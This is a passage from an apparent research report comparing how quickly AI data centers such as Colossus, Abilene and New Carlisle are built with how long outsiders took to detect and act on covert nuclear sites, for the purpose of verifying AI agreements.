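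Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reported that its sites took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt. The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2, its second site in Memphis. Epoch also forecast when several sites would reach one gigawatt, and its later records make it possible to check three of those dates:

| Site | Land clearing | First operation | 1 GW, forecast in November 2025 | 1 GW, later estimate |
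| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | February 2024 | June 2025 | January 2026 | March 2026, after 25 months |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February 2025 | October 2025 | February 2026 | April–June 2026, after 13–16 months |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | May 2024 | September 2025 | July 2026 | November 2026, after 29 months |

The site dates come from Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *Colossus 2* and *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. These records give IT power, which has to be converted to facility power for the last column. Epoch AI's *Methodology* multiplies IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Amazon and by 1.4 for most others, and puts each Abilene building at 147 MW of facility power. New Carlisle's 910 MW of IT power in March 2026 is therefore about 1,090 MW for the whole site. Abilene passes one gigawatt when seven of its eight buildings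 are online, and Epoch's November date for the last two is an estimate.

All three sites missed the forecast. In mid-January 2026, ten and a half months after land clearing began, Colossus 2 had 239 MW of IT power, or about a third of a gigawatt of facility power. The fastest observed time to one gigawatt is therefore 1.1 to 1.3 years, a little longer than the projected one year. These three records don't change the upper figure of 3.6 years.

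These dates could be off by months. Epoch thinks its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. It lists Colossus 2 at 946 MW in the site's own record but at 1,246 MW on another page. Epoch also estimates its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent, and most of the sites in it are in the United States. Small or secret sites could have quite different construction times.

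### What the 122 days at Colossus cover

On September 2, 2024, Musk posted that xAI had brought Colossus online "this weekend" and that the project had taken 122 days "from start to finish" (Fortune, 2024). That implies a start on May 1 or 2, which fits xAI's statement that it broke ground in May. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, construction began with a new road on the site on April 24, 131 days before Musk's post.

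The news site gentic.news says that the 122 days ended with the first training run in July 2024, rather than in September. That can't be right if Epoch's start date is correct, because a 122-day project ending in July must have started by March 31, more than three weeks before the road appeared. A likely explanation is that training began in July on part of the cluster and someone later attached the 122 days to that event. Epoch records 25,000 chips running on August 11 and 100,000 on September 2, so xAI did bring the site online in stages.

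NVIDIA's figure of 19 days measures the time from the first rack to the start of training. Training can start before all the racks have arrived, so the figure doesn't mean that workers installed 100,000 chips in 19 days.

The purchase date is less clear, as gentic.news reports that xAI acquired the former Electrolux factory in early 2024 without giving a day. Epoch dates the start to April, so Hetzner's June date for choosing the site looks too late. Whatever the exact date, the 122 days exclude the time spent finding the building, negotiating for it and ordering the first chips. Suppliers and property agents could have known about the project before satellite images could show any sign of it.

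xAI also says that it doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips in 92 days. If those days began on September 2, the expansion would have finished in early December. Epoch records 200,000 chips only on February 17, 2025, which is 168 days after September 2. The two figures can both be right if xAI counts from the start of work on the expansion, some weeks after the first 100,000 chips came online.

Reusing the factory explains much of the speed. Epoch usually allows 150 days to get from a finished roof to a running data center. Colossus started with a roof and took 131 days, though xAI also had to install power and cooling for 139 MW of computers in that time. The 24 months that others had told xAI to expect seems closer to the time needed for a new building.

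The permanent power supply took much longer. According to gentic.news, the local utility could not offer a large enough connection, so xAI set out to build its own substation and ran gas turbines in the meantime, which led to a dispute in Memphis. In March 2025, with 200,000 chips already running, satellite images showed a second substation almost connected. A third looked complete in February 2026. A builder willing to use temporary power can start training long before the site is finished.

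### Colossus 2 and the new campuses

Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou say xAI reached 200 MW at Colossus 2 in about six months, compared with about 15 months elsewhere. Epoch AI's records support the six-month figure for cooling equipment. Workers began clearing land next to an existing building on February 28, 2025, and by September 8 they had installed 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW. But the gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi were not yet fully connected. Epoch dates the first working cluster, with about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, to October 19, so the build took nearly eight months.

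The two campuses that started on bare land took twice as long. New Carlisle had its first seven buildings running after about 16 months, with 398 MW of IT power. Abilene's first building was also running after about 16 months, with 103 MW, and the campus reached 206 MW after about 19 months.

Construction times for both campuses look shorter when counted from a later starting point. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) says that construction at New Carlisle began in September 2024 and that seven buildings were running within seven months. But by September 2024, according to Epoch's dates, workers had already been clearing land for seven months. Abilene took 12 months counting from the start of vertical construction in September 2024, but land clearing had begun in May. Observers looking for new sites would want the land-clearing dates.

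Colossus 2's IT power roughly doubled between October 2025 and April 2026, to 490 MW, and nearly doubled again by mid-June, to 946 MW. Epoch AI's November 2026 ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, lists it second, behind New Carlisle (1,037 MW) and ahead of Abilene (824 MW). Epoch expects a third building to bring Colossus 2 to about 1,530 MW in early 2027.

Data centers give observers less time than the one-gigawatt dates suggest, because an owner can start training in the first building while workers are still pouring the foundations for the rest. The first cluster at Colossus 2 was equivalent to about 278,000 H100s. Under the same assumptions as before, a training run that takes 87 days on 100,000 H100s would take about a month on this cluster, so it could finish well before the site reached one gigawatt.

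### Delays and the wait for power

Abilene's later buildings took longer to build than its first two. *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy and data center projects, reports that the developer, Crusoe, began the third and fourth buildings in March 2025 and planned to finish them in March 2026. They were still not online in June. Epoch AI pushed back its Abilene dates in April, according to its *Changelog*, but it may still have been too optimistic, because it estimated that the two buildings started running in late May. By September 10, Oracle said it had delivered six of the eight buildings.

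Fast construction also caused problems after opening. Abilene went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of faults in power and cooling equipment, according to reporting by The Information that Cleanview cites. Repeated outages would make a training run take longer, so observers would regain some of the detection time lost to fast construction.

Electricity is the most common reason for a long wait. In Northern Virginia, the time to connect a data center to the grid grew from two years to as much as seven, and Ohio's biggest utility stopped taking requests. Building a private power plant can also be slow, as Cleanview reports waits of up to seven years for combined-cycle gas turbines, the efficient type that large power stations use. Large transformers, which a site needs to step down high-voltage power, often take two years or more to arrive.

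Developers have found ways to avoid the queues. In December 2024, Crusoe ordered ten turbines derived from aircraft engines, and in June 2025 it ordered 19 more. Texas took six days to approve Crusoe's permit application for a 360 MW power plant at Abilene. Vantage, another of OpenAI's partners, ordered more than 670 piston engines for a site in Shackelford County, Texas. As other developers did the same, the waits for this equipment grew too.

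These workarounds are expensive. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its data centers at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants but not the chips, compared with $9–11 billion for a typical site. They also don't always save time. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which runs on grid power, reached one gigawatt months before Abilene, although work on both began in the first half of 2024.

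Other projects have faced permit problems and political opposition. New Mexico's Land Office blocked a gas pipeline for one Stargate site in March 2026, and opponents in New Jersey repeatedly delayed the air permit for a power plant that would supply a data center for Microsoft. Epoch AI also lists financing and local opposition among the obstacles to the Stargate program, and notes that Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future data centers.

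Whether such delays help observers depends on when they occur and who can see them. A four-year wait for a grid connection adds four years to the detection window, but only if the utility or a regulator discloses the request. At Abilene, Crusoe filed for its power plant around August 2024, about three months after land clearing began, so the filing helped explain the site but gave no earlier warning of it.

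A secretive owner could shorten the wait by taking over a factory that already has a strong grid connection. Stargate will probably do this openly at Lordstown, since the Foxconn plant there already has a substation. Epoch expects that data center to draw no more than 0.3 gigawatts, which is still about twenty times what 10,000 H100s need. A government could also give its own project priority for a grid connection. The queues are therefore an obstacle to commercial gigawatt sites, but weaker evidence about how long a smaller state project would take.

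### The two ranges on a common scale

Build times in the sources have different starting points. Reactor records start when the first concrete is poured, which is after visible site work begins, so reactor build times look somewhat shorter here than they are.

| Facility | Start of count | End of count | Months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power reactors connected in 2025 | First concrete | Grid connection | 62–163 |
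| Urenco's enrichment plant, New Mexico | Start of construction | First enrichment | About 48 |
| Hanford B Reactor | Early construction work | Reactor start-up | 11–15 |
| Oak Ridge reprocessing plant (estimate only) | Start of construction | Operation | 4–6 |
| New Carlisle and Abilene | Land clearing | First buildings running | 16 |
| Colossus 2 | Land clearing | First cluster running | 8 |
| Colossus 1 | First site work | 100,000 chips running | 4 |

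The construction times listed here for commercial nuclear plants and AI data centers don't overlap. The slowest data center in Epoch's 2025 range needs 3.6 years to reach one gigawatt, while the fastest reactor connected in 2025 took 62 months (about 5.2 years). The only nuclear entries that overlap with data centers, at about 4 to 16 months, are a wartime reactor and an untested design.

Adding production time brings the fast cases closer together. The IAEA allows one to three months to turn plutonium in used fuel into metal bomb parts once the plants exist. The Oak Ridge reprocessing plant would take four to six months to build, so it could lead to bomb parts five to nine months after construction starts. Colossus 1 could have finished the 87-day training run about seven months after the first site work, and Colossus 2 after nearly nine. Observers who need eight months would be late for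 Colossus 1, would have less than a month to spare at Colossus 2, and could easily be late for the Oak Ridge plant. At Abilene, they would have about ten months to spare.

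## Nuclear case histories

The examples so far assumed that observers need eight months, but that figure is invented. Governments have built enough undeclared nuclear plants to show how long observers take in practice. The table shows when outsiders noticed seven of these sites, in Israel, Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea, and when they correctly identified them. "First outside action" counts any open step against the site, from an inspection to an air strike, whether or not it worked.

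| Site | Construction start | First notice | Correct interpretation | First outside action | First operation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dimona, Israel | About 1958 | Summer 1960 | December 1960 | 1961, visit by American scientists | About 1963 |
| Tarmiya, Iraq | Late 1980s | 1991 | Summer 1991 | Early 1991, wartime bombing | 1990, on a small scale |
| Natanz, Iran | About 2001 | By August 2002 | 2002 | 2003, inspection | 2003, pilot plant |
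| Al Kibar, Syria | 2001 | 2005–06 | Spring 2007 | September 2007, Israeli air strike | Never |
| Fordow, Iran | 2002 or 2006–07 (disputed) | 2006 | Early 2009 | September 2009, public disclosure | About the start of 2012 |
| Yongbyon enrichment hall, North Korea | After April 2009 | November 2010 | November 2010 | None known | By November 2010 |
| Newer Yongbyon building | December 2024 | By June 2025 | June 2025 (likely), August 2026 (confirmed) | None known | Possibly early 2026 |

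Several of the older dates are accurate only to within about a year. The dates of first notice also depend on what intelligence services chose to reveal, and they may have known some things earlier.

### Sites that nobody noticed in time

Iraq's enrichment plant at Tarmiya used large electromagnets instead of centrifuges. Iraq had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear center while engineers built Tarmiya elsewhere. American forces bombed the plant during the Gulf War in early 1991 without knowing what it was, and inspectors worked out its purpose that summer. By then the plant had separated small amounts of uranium. Iraq might have kept the secret longer if it had not invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed.

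The enrichment hall at Yongbyon is the closest nuclear equivalent to a data center in a converted factory. North Korea expelled inspectors in April 2009. In November 2010 it showed a finished hall to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. His hosts said the hall held 2,000 centrifuges and was already running. North Korea had built it in at most 19 months, and no outsider had publicly identified it, although satellites regularly photographed the site. Engineers had put the centrifuges inside an existing fuel-fabrication building, so satellites could see little more than a new roof. North Korea had probably made and tested the centrifuges elsewhere first, so the 19 months cover only the installation.

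### A reactor disguised as an ordinary building

Syria spent about six years building a reactor at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates, and American intelligence had hints of the project for most of that time. According to the U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), analysts judged by 2003 that contacts between North Korean nuclear officials and senior Syrians were probably about nuclear work, but did not know where it was taking place. In 2005 they learned of a joint project somewhere in the Dayr az Zawr region. A search of satellite images then turned up a large unidentified building.

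Syria had added a light roof and thin curtain walls to disguise the building's outline, which was much like that of North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon. Analysts could see no large power supply, ventilation or cooling system in overhead images. They went back through older images, but the only sharp ones showed the building after its exterior was complete.

In the spring of 2007, the United States obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some of them inside the building during construction. They showed the steel liner of a reactor vessel and the tubes for its control rods. Analysts checked that the windows, doors and ducts matched the satellite view. Working out what the building was had taken one to two years and had depended on a human source or a theft, since better satellite images of the finished exterior would not have helped much. Israel had failed to spot Libya's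 secret nuclear purchases, which reportedly led it to reread old intelligence and make its own discovery.

Israel bombed the reactor on September 6, 2007, about five months after the evidence became conclusive. Roughly a month before the strike, workers had finished the cooling-water pipeline and pump house, the last outwardly visible work before start-up. American officials had been considering diplomacy backed by a threat of force, but Israel saw the reactor as a threat to its existence and acted alone.

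American analysts had high confidence that the building was a reactor, but low confidence that it was part of a weapons program. They could think of no other use for it, but they had not found a reprocessing plant or any work on a bomb. A government that insisted on high confidence on every point before acting could easily have waited until the reactor was running.

Syria would still have needed to run the reactor and extract the plutonium, so the detection window was longer than these dates suggest. But bombing a running reactor could spread radioactive material, so the practical deadline for an air strike was start-up.

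### When work on Fordow began

Opposition groups exposed Natanz, a large Iranian enrichment plant, in August 2002, and this led to the discovery of Fordow. According to the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), Iran had to let inspectors into Natanz, and they would notice any attempt to make weapons uranium there. Iran would therefore need a secret plant if it wanted to be able to make weapons uranium, so American intelligence and its allies went looking for one.

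Iran's Fordow enrichment plant is inside a mountain near Qom, on a Revolutionary Guard base. Satellite images show no tunnel entrances there in February 2000 and two covered ones in June 2004. The site looks much the same in images from March 2005 and January 2006, but by mid-June 2007 a large stock of construction materials lay beside the entrances. In *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date*, Brannan therefore dated the start of the plant's construction to between January 2006 and June 2007. Another image, from June 10, 2006, showed no construction, so Brannan (2009) narrowed the range to one year in *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date*. Both estimates assume that Iran dug the early tunnels for another purpose.

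Iran gave a slightly later date, telling the IAEA that its atomic energy organization had received the site in the second half of 2007 and started building then, according to the IAEA report quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2009). That is hard to reconcile with the materials already at the site in June. Brannan thinks work must have begun at least several weeks earlier. The head of Iran's atomic energy organization gave a third date, saying that his agency took over the site in 2008, according to Porter (2009), an investigative journalist.

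These differences of a few months mattered legally because Iran had announced in March 2007 that it was dropping modified Code 3.1, the early-reporting rule. American officials said construction had begun before the announcement. Brannan's one-year range for the start of construction extends about three months past the announcement, so the public images neither confirm nor refute that claim.

In 2018 Israel seized an archive of Iranian nuclear documents that suggests a much earlier start for Fordow. Albright, Pabian and Stricker, in *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir*, match the archive's tunnel diagrams to Fordow's entrances and date a photograph of the support buildings to 2004 or earlier. They conclude that Iran began the plant as early as 2002, as part of a program to build five nuclear warheads. The plant was designed to enrich uranium from about 3 percent to above 90 percent.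 Starting with partly enriched uranium would roughly triple the yearly output, to enough for one or two bombs.

The earlier and later dates are compatible if Iran built the plant in two phases. Iran reorganized its weapons program in 2003, and the images show an almost idle site from 2004 to mid-2006, followed by much heavier work. Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009), which summarizes the IAEA's findings, also describes construction between 2002 and 2004 that resumed in 2006. The archive is strong evidence for the original purpose of the tunnels because it comes from the builders' own files, but it contains nothing about what happened to the plant after 2003. Iran may have abandoned its plan to enrich uranium there and later revived it.

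The first outward sign that could have led to detection was the tunnel work of 2002 to 2004. Observers who saw the entrances could have known that Iran was digging, but not what the tunnels were for.

### When outsiders understood Fordow

The CIA noticed when Iran moved an anti-aircraft battery to the mountain in 2006, according to TIME's *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure* (2009). The battery suggested that Iran valued whatever was inside. Analysts considered several explanations, and some warned that the site could be a decoy. They reached high confidence that it was a nuclear facility only in early 2009, about three years later. They relied on multiple sources. A security consultant told TIME that these included infiltrated Iranian computers.

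The White House then held the information back for use in negotiations, although European governments wanted to disclose the plant immediately. According to the U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*, American leaders asked in the summer for a finished briefing by the third week of September. Iran wrote to the IAEA about the plant on September 21, apparently after learning that others knew of it. The United States and its allies briefed the agency on September 24, and the American, British and French leaders went public the next day.

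Officials told reporters that they had been "aware of this facility for several years". Porter disputes the impression this gives, citing a November 2007 American intelligence estimate that Iran's covert enrichment work had probably stopped in 2003 and had probably not restarted "through at least mid-2007". Porter argues that American intelligence therefore had no evidence of a secret enrichment plant at that point, and that Iran began building Fordow well after the officials said it did.

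Porter is probably right that the analysts had not identified an enrichment plant under construction, since they would hardly have written that sentence if they had. But their failure to recognize a plant in 2007 doesn't show that Iran had not started one, and both the June 2007 image and the archive point to earlier work. The officials' claim to years of awareness makes sense if they meant that they had been watching a suspicious mountain, but it is misleading if it suggests that they had known all along what Iran was building there.

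Porter also found a contradiction about why Iran disclosed the plant. An official at the briefing said Iran had learned that the plant was no longer secret, but in written answers from the same day, the government said, "We do not know."

The 2009 interpretation of Fordow was correct but incomplete. The American government thought Iran could use the site either for centrifuge research or for making weapons-grade uranium. When inspectors arrived in late October, they found one hall with pipes suited to low-enriched uranium. In the other, workers were removing the pipes and cutting away rock to enlarge the area where uranium enters the centrifuges. By the next visit two weeks later, workers had removed all the pipework.

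Albright and colleagues report that several inspectors suspected Iran had designed that second hall for weapons uranium. Operators must keep highly enriched uranium in small containers to avoid an accidental chain reaction, so the original small feed area would have suited that purpose. Iran said it had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed larger ovens to heat the uranium. Albright and colleagues find the inspectors' explanation the most convincing but acknowledge that some evidence contradicts it. Western intelligence apparently did not know about Fordow's part in the earlier warhead program until 2018.

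Iran built Fordow slowly enough to give observers time to identify it. In September 2009, American intelligence agencies expected no enrichment there before 2010 and thought the plant could then make about one bomb's worth of uranium a year. On those estimates, at least 15 months of the detection window remained. If Iran had finished Fordow in 19 months, the longest the Yongbyon hall could have taken, Brannan's dates imply that the plant would have been ready between January 2008 and January 2009. The CIA would then have become confident about the plant's purpose at about the time it opened, or up to a year later.

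### Fordow after its discovery

Disclosure led to inspections at Fordow but did not close the plant. Iran began enriching uranium there around the start of 2012. The 2015 nuclear deal stopped the enrichment, but negotiators could not persuade Iran to give up the plant. Iran resumed enrichment there after the United States left the deal.

On June 22, 2025, almost 16 years after the disclosure, American aircraft dropped 12 very large penetrating bombs on Fordow, two at each of six points, according to CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said the centrifuges were "no longer operational", Breeden reported in *Centrifuges at Fordo 'No Longer Operational,' U.N. nuclear watchdog head says*. Iran seems to have expected the attack, since images from the preceding days probably show workers sealing the tunnel entrances, according to TWZ's *Iran's Fordow Nuclear Site Likely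 Sealed Up Before B-2 Strikes* (2025).

Since then, outsiders have again had to rely on overhead imagery to interpret activity at Fordow. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) found that work there by November 2025 had been mainly damage assessment and minimal clean-up. In early 2026 the IAEA saw activity at the site but could not determine its purpose without access, according to PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*.

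Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports that rubble still blocked all four tunnel entrances in mid-May 2026. According to an unconfirmed estimate, up to 80 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent could still be inside. With further enrichment, that would be nearly enough for two bombs, judging by the IAEA's estimate for the whole stockpile. Later strikes in the area reportedly hit air defenses and a nearby research center instead of the plant.

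### Sites that outsiders understood but did not stop

Israel began building a reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, around 1958 with French help. The United States first learned of the project in the summer of 1960, when an American corporate official mentioned it to diplomats in Tel Aviv, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2015). *The US Discovery of Israel's Dimona Complex* (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2015) calls the failure to spot earlier warning signs a notable intelligence lapse.

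Israel and France both tried to mislead the Americans. An Israeli finance official told American visitors that the site was a textile plant, an answer he later said he had improvised. A member of the French atomic energy commission denied that it was helping Israel build a nuclear power reactor. The National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed* points out that the denial was literally true, because the reactor at Dimona was not for generating power.

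These stories did not work for long. By December 2, 1960, an American intelligence committee had identified both a large reactor and a plant for separating plutonium, according to Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb*. Interpreting the evidence had taken about five months.

The United States then had more than six years to respond. Cohen and Burr's *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* describes how President Kennedy pressed Israel to accept regular inspections, but Israel gave American scientists stage-managed tours in 1961 and 1962. The tours made some American intelligence analysts more suspicious. In February 1967, Israeli sources told the American embassy that Israel had finished a reprocessing plant at Dimona or was about to, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*.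 Israel secretly assembled its first nuclear devices on the eve of the Six-Day War that June, according to the history website Bunk.

Cohen and Burr also argued, in a Politico Magazine article quoted by the blog Progress Pond, that Dimona might not have survived if Washington had found it even a year earlier. Nobody can test that claim, but early pressure has an advantage beyond the extra months. A government gives up less by abandoning a half-dug foundation than a nearly finished reactor, so the same threat may be less effective a year later. Still, the United States failed to stop Dimona with six years' warning, and a seventh would probably not have been enough unless it had also pressed Israel much harder.

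The newer building at Yongbyon shows how quickly outsiders can identify a plant when they already watch the site and know what a similar one looks like. Workers dug the first foundation holes in mid-December 2024, according to CSIS's *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon Complete* (2026). While the frame was still open, satellites could see a large central hall with offices along its sides and ends. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) notes that this layout resembles the suspected enrichment plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang. The hall had a roof by April 10, so analysts had less than four months to see its layout from above.

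On June 9, 2025, Grossi told the IAEA's board that the agency was watching a new building similar to Kangson. Lewis and Lair report in *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon* that they had already been monitoring what appeared to be the same site. Outsiders could therefore tell what the building was likely for less than six months after work began.

Confirming it took another 14 months. CSIS urges caution about declaring any North Korean site nuclear without an inspection, citing Kumchang-ni, a suspected underground site where American inspectors found only empty tunnels in 1999. The best evidence about the new building came from North Korea's state media, which published photographs of Kim Jong Un's visit to an enrichment plant on June 3, 2026. Five days later, Grossi said the interior matched what the IAEA had observed at Yongbyon, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils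 New Enrichment Facility*. An IAEA report of August 28 then identified the building as an enrichment plant with centrifuges on both floors and room for up to 28 cascades (linked groups of centrifuges), according to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA* (2026).

The plant may already have been running for months. *IAEA discovers new uranium enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) reports that the agency saw part of the plant's cooling system operating early in the year. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) cites an estimate by VERTIC, a verification research group, that North Korea's enrichment plants could together make about 375 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, or about 13 significant quantities. North Korea rejects the IAEA's authority, and no government has publicly taken action to stop the new plant.

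Iran has also continued a large project in full view. In 2020 it announced that it was building an underground centrifuge factory near Natanz, at a site known abroad as Pickaxe Mountain. According to Ynet, construction continued after the strikes of June 2025, and by August 2026 President Trump had repeatedly threatened to attack the site but had not done so.

### How long each step took

The dates give rough durations for each step:

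| Site | Start to notice | Notice to interpretation | Interpretation to first outside action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dimona | About 2 years | About 5 months | A few months |
| Tarmiya | Several years | Months | Bombed before anyone understood it |
| Natanz | About a year | Months at most | Months |
| Al Kibar | 4–5 years | 1–2 years | About 5 months |
| Fordow | Up to 4 years | About 3 years | 6–8 months |
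| Yongbyon hall | Up to 19 months | Immediate | No known action |
| Newer Yongbyon building | Under 6 months | Immediate for a likely answer, 14 months for confirmation | No known action |

Noticing was the longest stage at Tarmiya, Natanz, Al Kibar and the older Yongbyon hall. At Fordow, noticing took slightly longer than interpretation if work began in 2002, but interpretation took almost all the time if work began in 2006. Dimona looks quick only because the table stops at the first outside action, a visit by scientists. Neither that visit nor anything else in the next six years ended the project.

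In six of the seven cases, construction seems to have gone on for about a year or more before observers knew what the site was. The delay was longest at Al Kibar, where Syria had nearly finished a six-year project before the evidence became conclusive. Al Kibar was also the only site that outsiders stopped before it began operating. At Natanz and Fordow, exposure during construction led to inspections, which made secret bomb production harder but left Iran with two large enrichment plants.

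These durations probably overstate how long observers need in a hurry, because they sometimes had time to wait. The White House could hold back its evidence about Fordow because it did not expect the plant to open that year. The fastest known time for each step may be a better guide to what observers can do. They noticed the newer Yongbyon building within six months, understood what Dimona was within about five months, and responded to Al Kibar about five months after identifying it. These times total 16 months, or 11 if observers can immediately recognize a site because it resembles one they already know.

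Those 11 to 16 months are longer than the eight months in the hypothetical case and the roughly seven that Colossus 1 would have needed from first site work to a finished training run. The comparison is very rough because it combines cases from three countries and three decades. It is also rough because the IAEA and the independent analysts had noticed the Yongbyon building some time before June 2025. Still, the nuclear record gives little reason to assume that observers can complete all three steps within a few months.

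### The record of inspections

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds no case in about fifty years of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's standard safeguards. The safeguards were much worse at detecting undeclared sites. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all pursued nuclear weapons by building secret facilities while under these safeguards, and the agency failed to notice.

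The inspection system was designed to concentrate on sites that states had declared, so it was weak at finding undeclared ones. Iraq's near success persuaded governments to strengthen it. The Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that the IAEA began to apply in the late 1990s, gives inspectors more information and wider access. Baker knows of no major failure under the protocol, but calls it nearly untested against secret weapons work, because no state is known to have tried to build or run a secret fuel plant while the protocol applied.

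Iran is a partial exception. Inspectors used the protocol to take samples at three suspected sites and found uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain, but Baker could not establish how long after the activity the inspectors found the particles. The agency can also take a long time to clear a state. In 2021 it was still evaluating whether undeclared material or activities existed in 60 of the 132 states with both kinds of agreement in force.

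The Additional Protocol may have caused the pause at Fordow. Iran applied it voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006, and visible work on the mountain almost stopped between 2004 and mid-2006. Iran had also just reorganized its weapons program, so the timing may be a coincidence.

Baker also finds that no country that promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons has acquired them while still a member. That is encouraging, but it excludes both countries in the table that built bombs. Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal years before its first test.

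The IAEA was not the first to expose any of the five sites that were discovered before 2011 without the help of a war. The first public or official lead to Dimona came from a corporate official, the lead to Natanz from an opposition group, the leads to Al Kibar and Fordow from intelligence services, and the lead to Yongbyon from North Korea's own invitation.

### Sites missing from the record

The table includes only sites that somebody found or the owner revealed. It omits sites that stayed hidden, where observers probably performed worst.

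A simple example shows how much this could distort the average. Suppose observers have the same chance of finding a hidden site each year and would need five years on average to find one, but any site they miss for five years stays secret for good. They would find 63 percent of the sites, after an average of 2.1 years. A historian who studied only those sites would conclude that discovery takes about two years instead of five.

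In late 2009, soon after Fordow was revealed, FAS's *Figuring Out Fordow* argued that the plant was far too small to make commercial fuel and also too small to be of much use to a weapons program. It suggested that Iran might therefore have planned several such plants, of which outsiders had found only one. Others disputed the calculation. According to Iran Watch, the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Fordow could produce up to twice as much weapons uranium as FAS had calculated.

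The archive further weakens the argument that Fordow's small size points to hidden sister plants, although it doesn't rule them out. If Iran planned to feed Fordow with uranium already partly enriched at another plant, one plant of that size could produce enough for one or two bombs a year. The number of enrichment sites in North Korea is also uncertain. CSIS cites a March 2026 report that South Korea's unification minister had named Kusong as a third.

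Baker gives two reasons to think few large nuclear secrets remain. Governments often want others to know about their bombs, because a secret weapon deters nobody and brings no prestige, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. But Israel and South Africa did not announce their weapons quickly. The argument is also much stronger for finished bombs than for a plant like Fordow, which a government might keep in reserve and would want to hide.

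The table probably also omits some early detections. If an intelligence service spots a site in its first months and quietly persuades the owner to stop, both sides may keep it secret. Leaving out such cases would make observers look slower than they are. Nobody outside those governments can count them, so the true average could be shorter or longer than the table suggests.

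## What outsiders have seen of AI data centers

Companies have mostly announced their largest AI data centers, often before the computers were running, whereas Israel, Iran and Syria hid their nuclear plants. The data centers can therefore show how quickly people interpret and respond to a project they have been told about, but not how well a government could hide one. The best-documented case is Colossus 1, which a small group kept secret for its first few weeks.

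### Who knew about Colossus 1, and when

xAI did not buy the Memphis factory in 2023. Phoenix Investors' *Soon to be Home to the World’s Largest Supercomputer*, a notice from the landlord, says that Phoenix itself purchased the building from Electrolux that December. The price was $35 million, according to CommercialSearch's *SpaceX Pays $185M for Memphis Data Center*. xAI had leased it by March 2024, as CoStar's *Home to One of the World’s Largest Supercomputers* reports, so the "early 2024" acquisition in gentic.news was probably the lease.

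Local officials negotiated with xAI behind closed doors for months, according to *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, a timeline by the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposes the project's gas turbines. An NPR story, Michigan Public's *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer* (2024), reports that utility officials signed nondisclosure agreements. The mayor and the chamber of commerce also knew about the project. The district's councilwoman learned of it from the evening news on June 5, when the chamber announced it. The chamber would not give the location, citing "global security concerns". By July 9 the local utility had published an aerial picture with the site's substations marked.

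| Date | Event | Time until 100,000 chips were running |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2023 | Phoenix buys the factory | 8–9 months |
| By March 2024 | xAI leases it | At least 5 months |
| April 24, 2024 | First visible site work | 131 days |
| June 5, 2024 | Public announcement | 89 days |
| July 9, 2024, at the latest | Location public | 55 days |
| August 11, 2024 | 25,000 chips running | 22 days |
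| September 2, 2024 | 100,000 chips running | 0 |

The public therefore had just under 13 weeks between the announcement and the completion of the first phase. If training began on part of the cluster in July, it started only four to eight weeks after the announcement. An 87-day training run on the full cluster, started when the first phase was complete, would have ended almost six months after the announcement. The observers in the earlier example need seven months to interpret a site and respond, so they would have been more than a month late, even though xAI's announcement had already alerted them to the site.

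*The Factory That Changed Everything*, a newsletter article on infrastructure, claims that a dataset of land records, company filings and permits detected the project on December 1, 2023, 187 days before the announcement. This looks like hindsight, because a deed from that month could show that a property company had bought an empty factory, but could hardly show that an AI company would rent it. The article also says that xAI had been building for six months by June, which doesn't fit Epoch's images or the lease date.

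### What the roof hid

The existing building removed most of the usual signs of construction. Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a 2026 study, lists eight stages that analysts can follow from above:

1. site clearing
2. planning of the data hall
3. foundations
4. steel frame
5. roof
6. cladding
7. cooling equipment and substations
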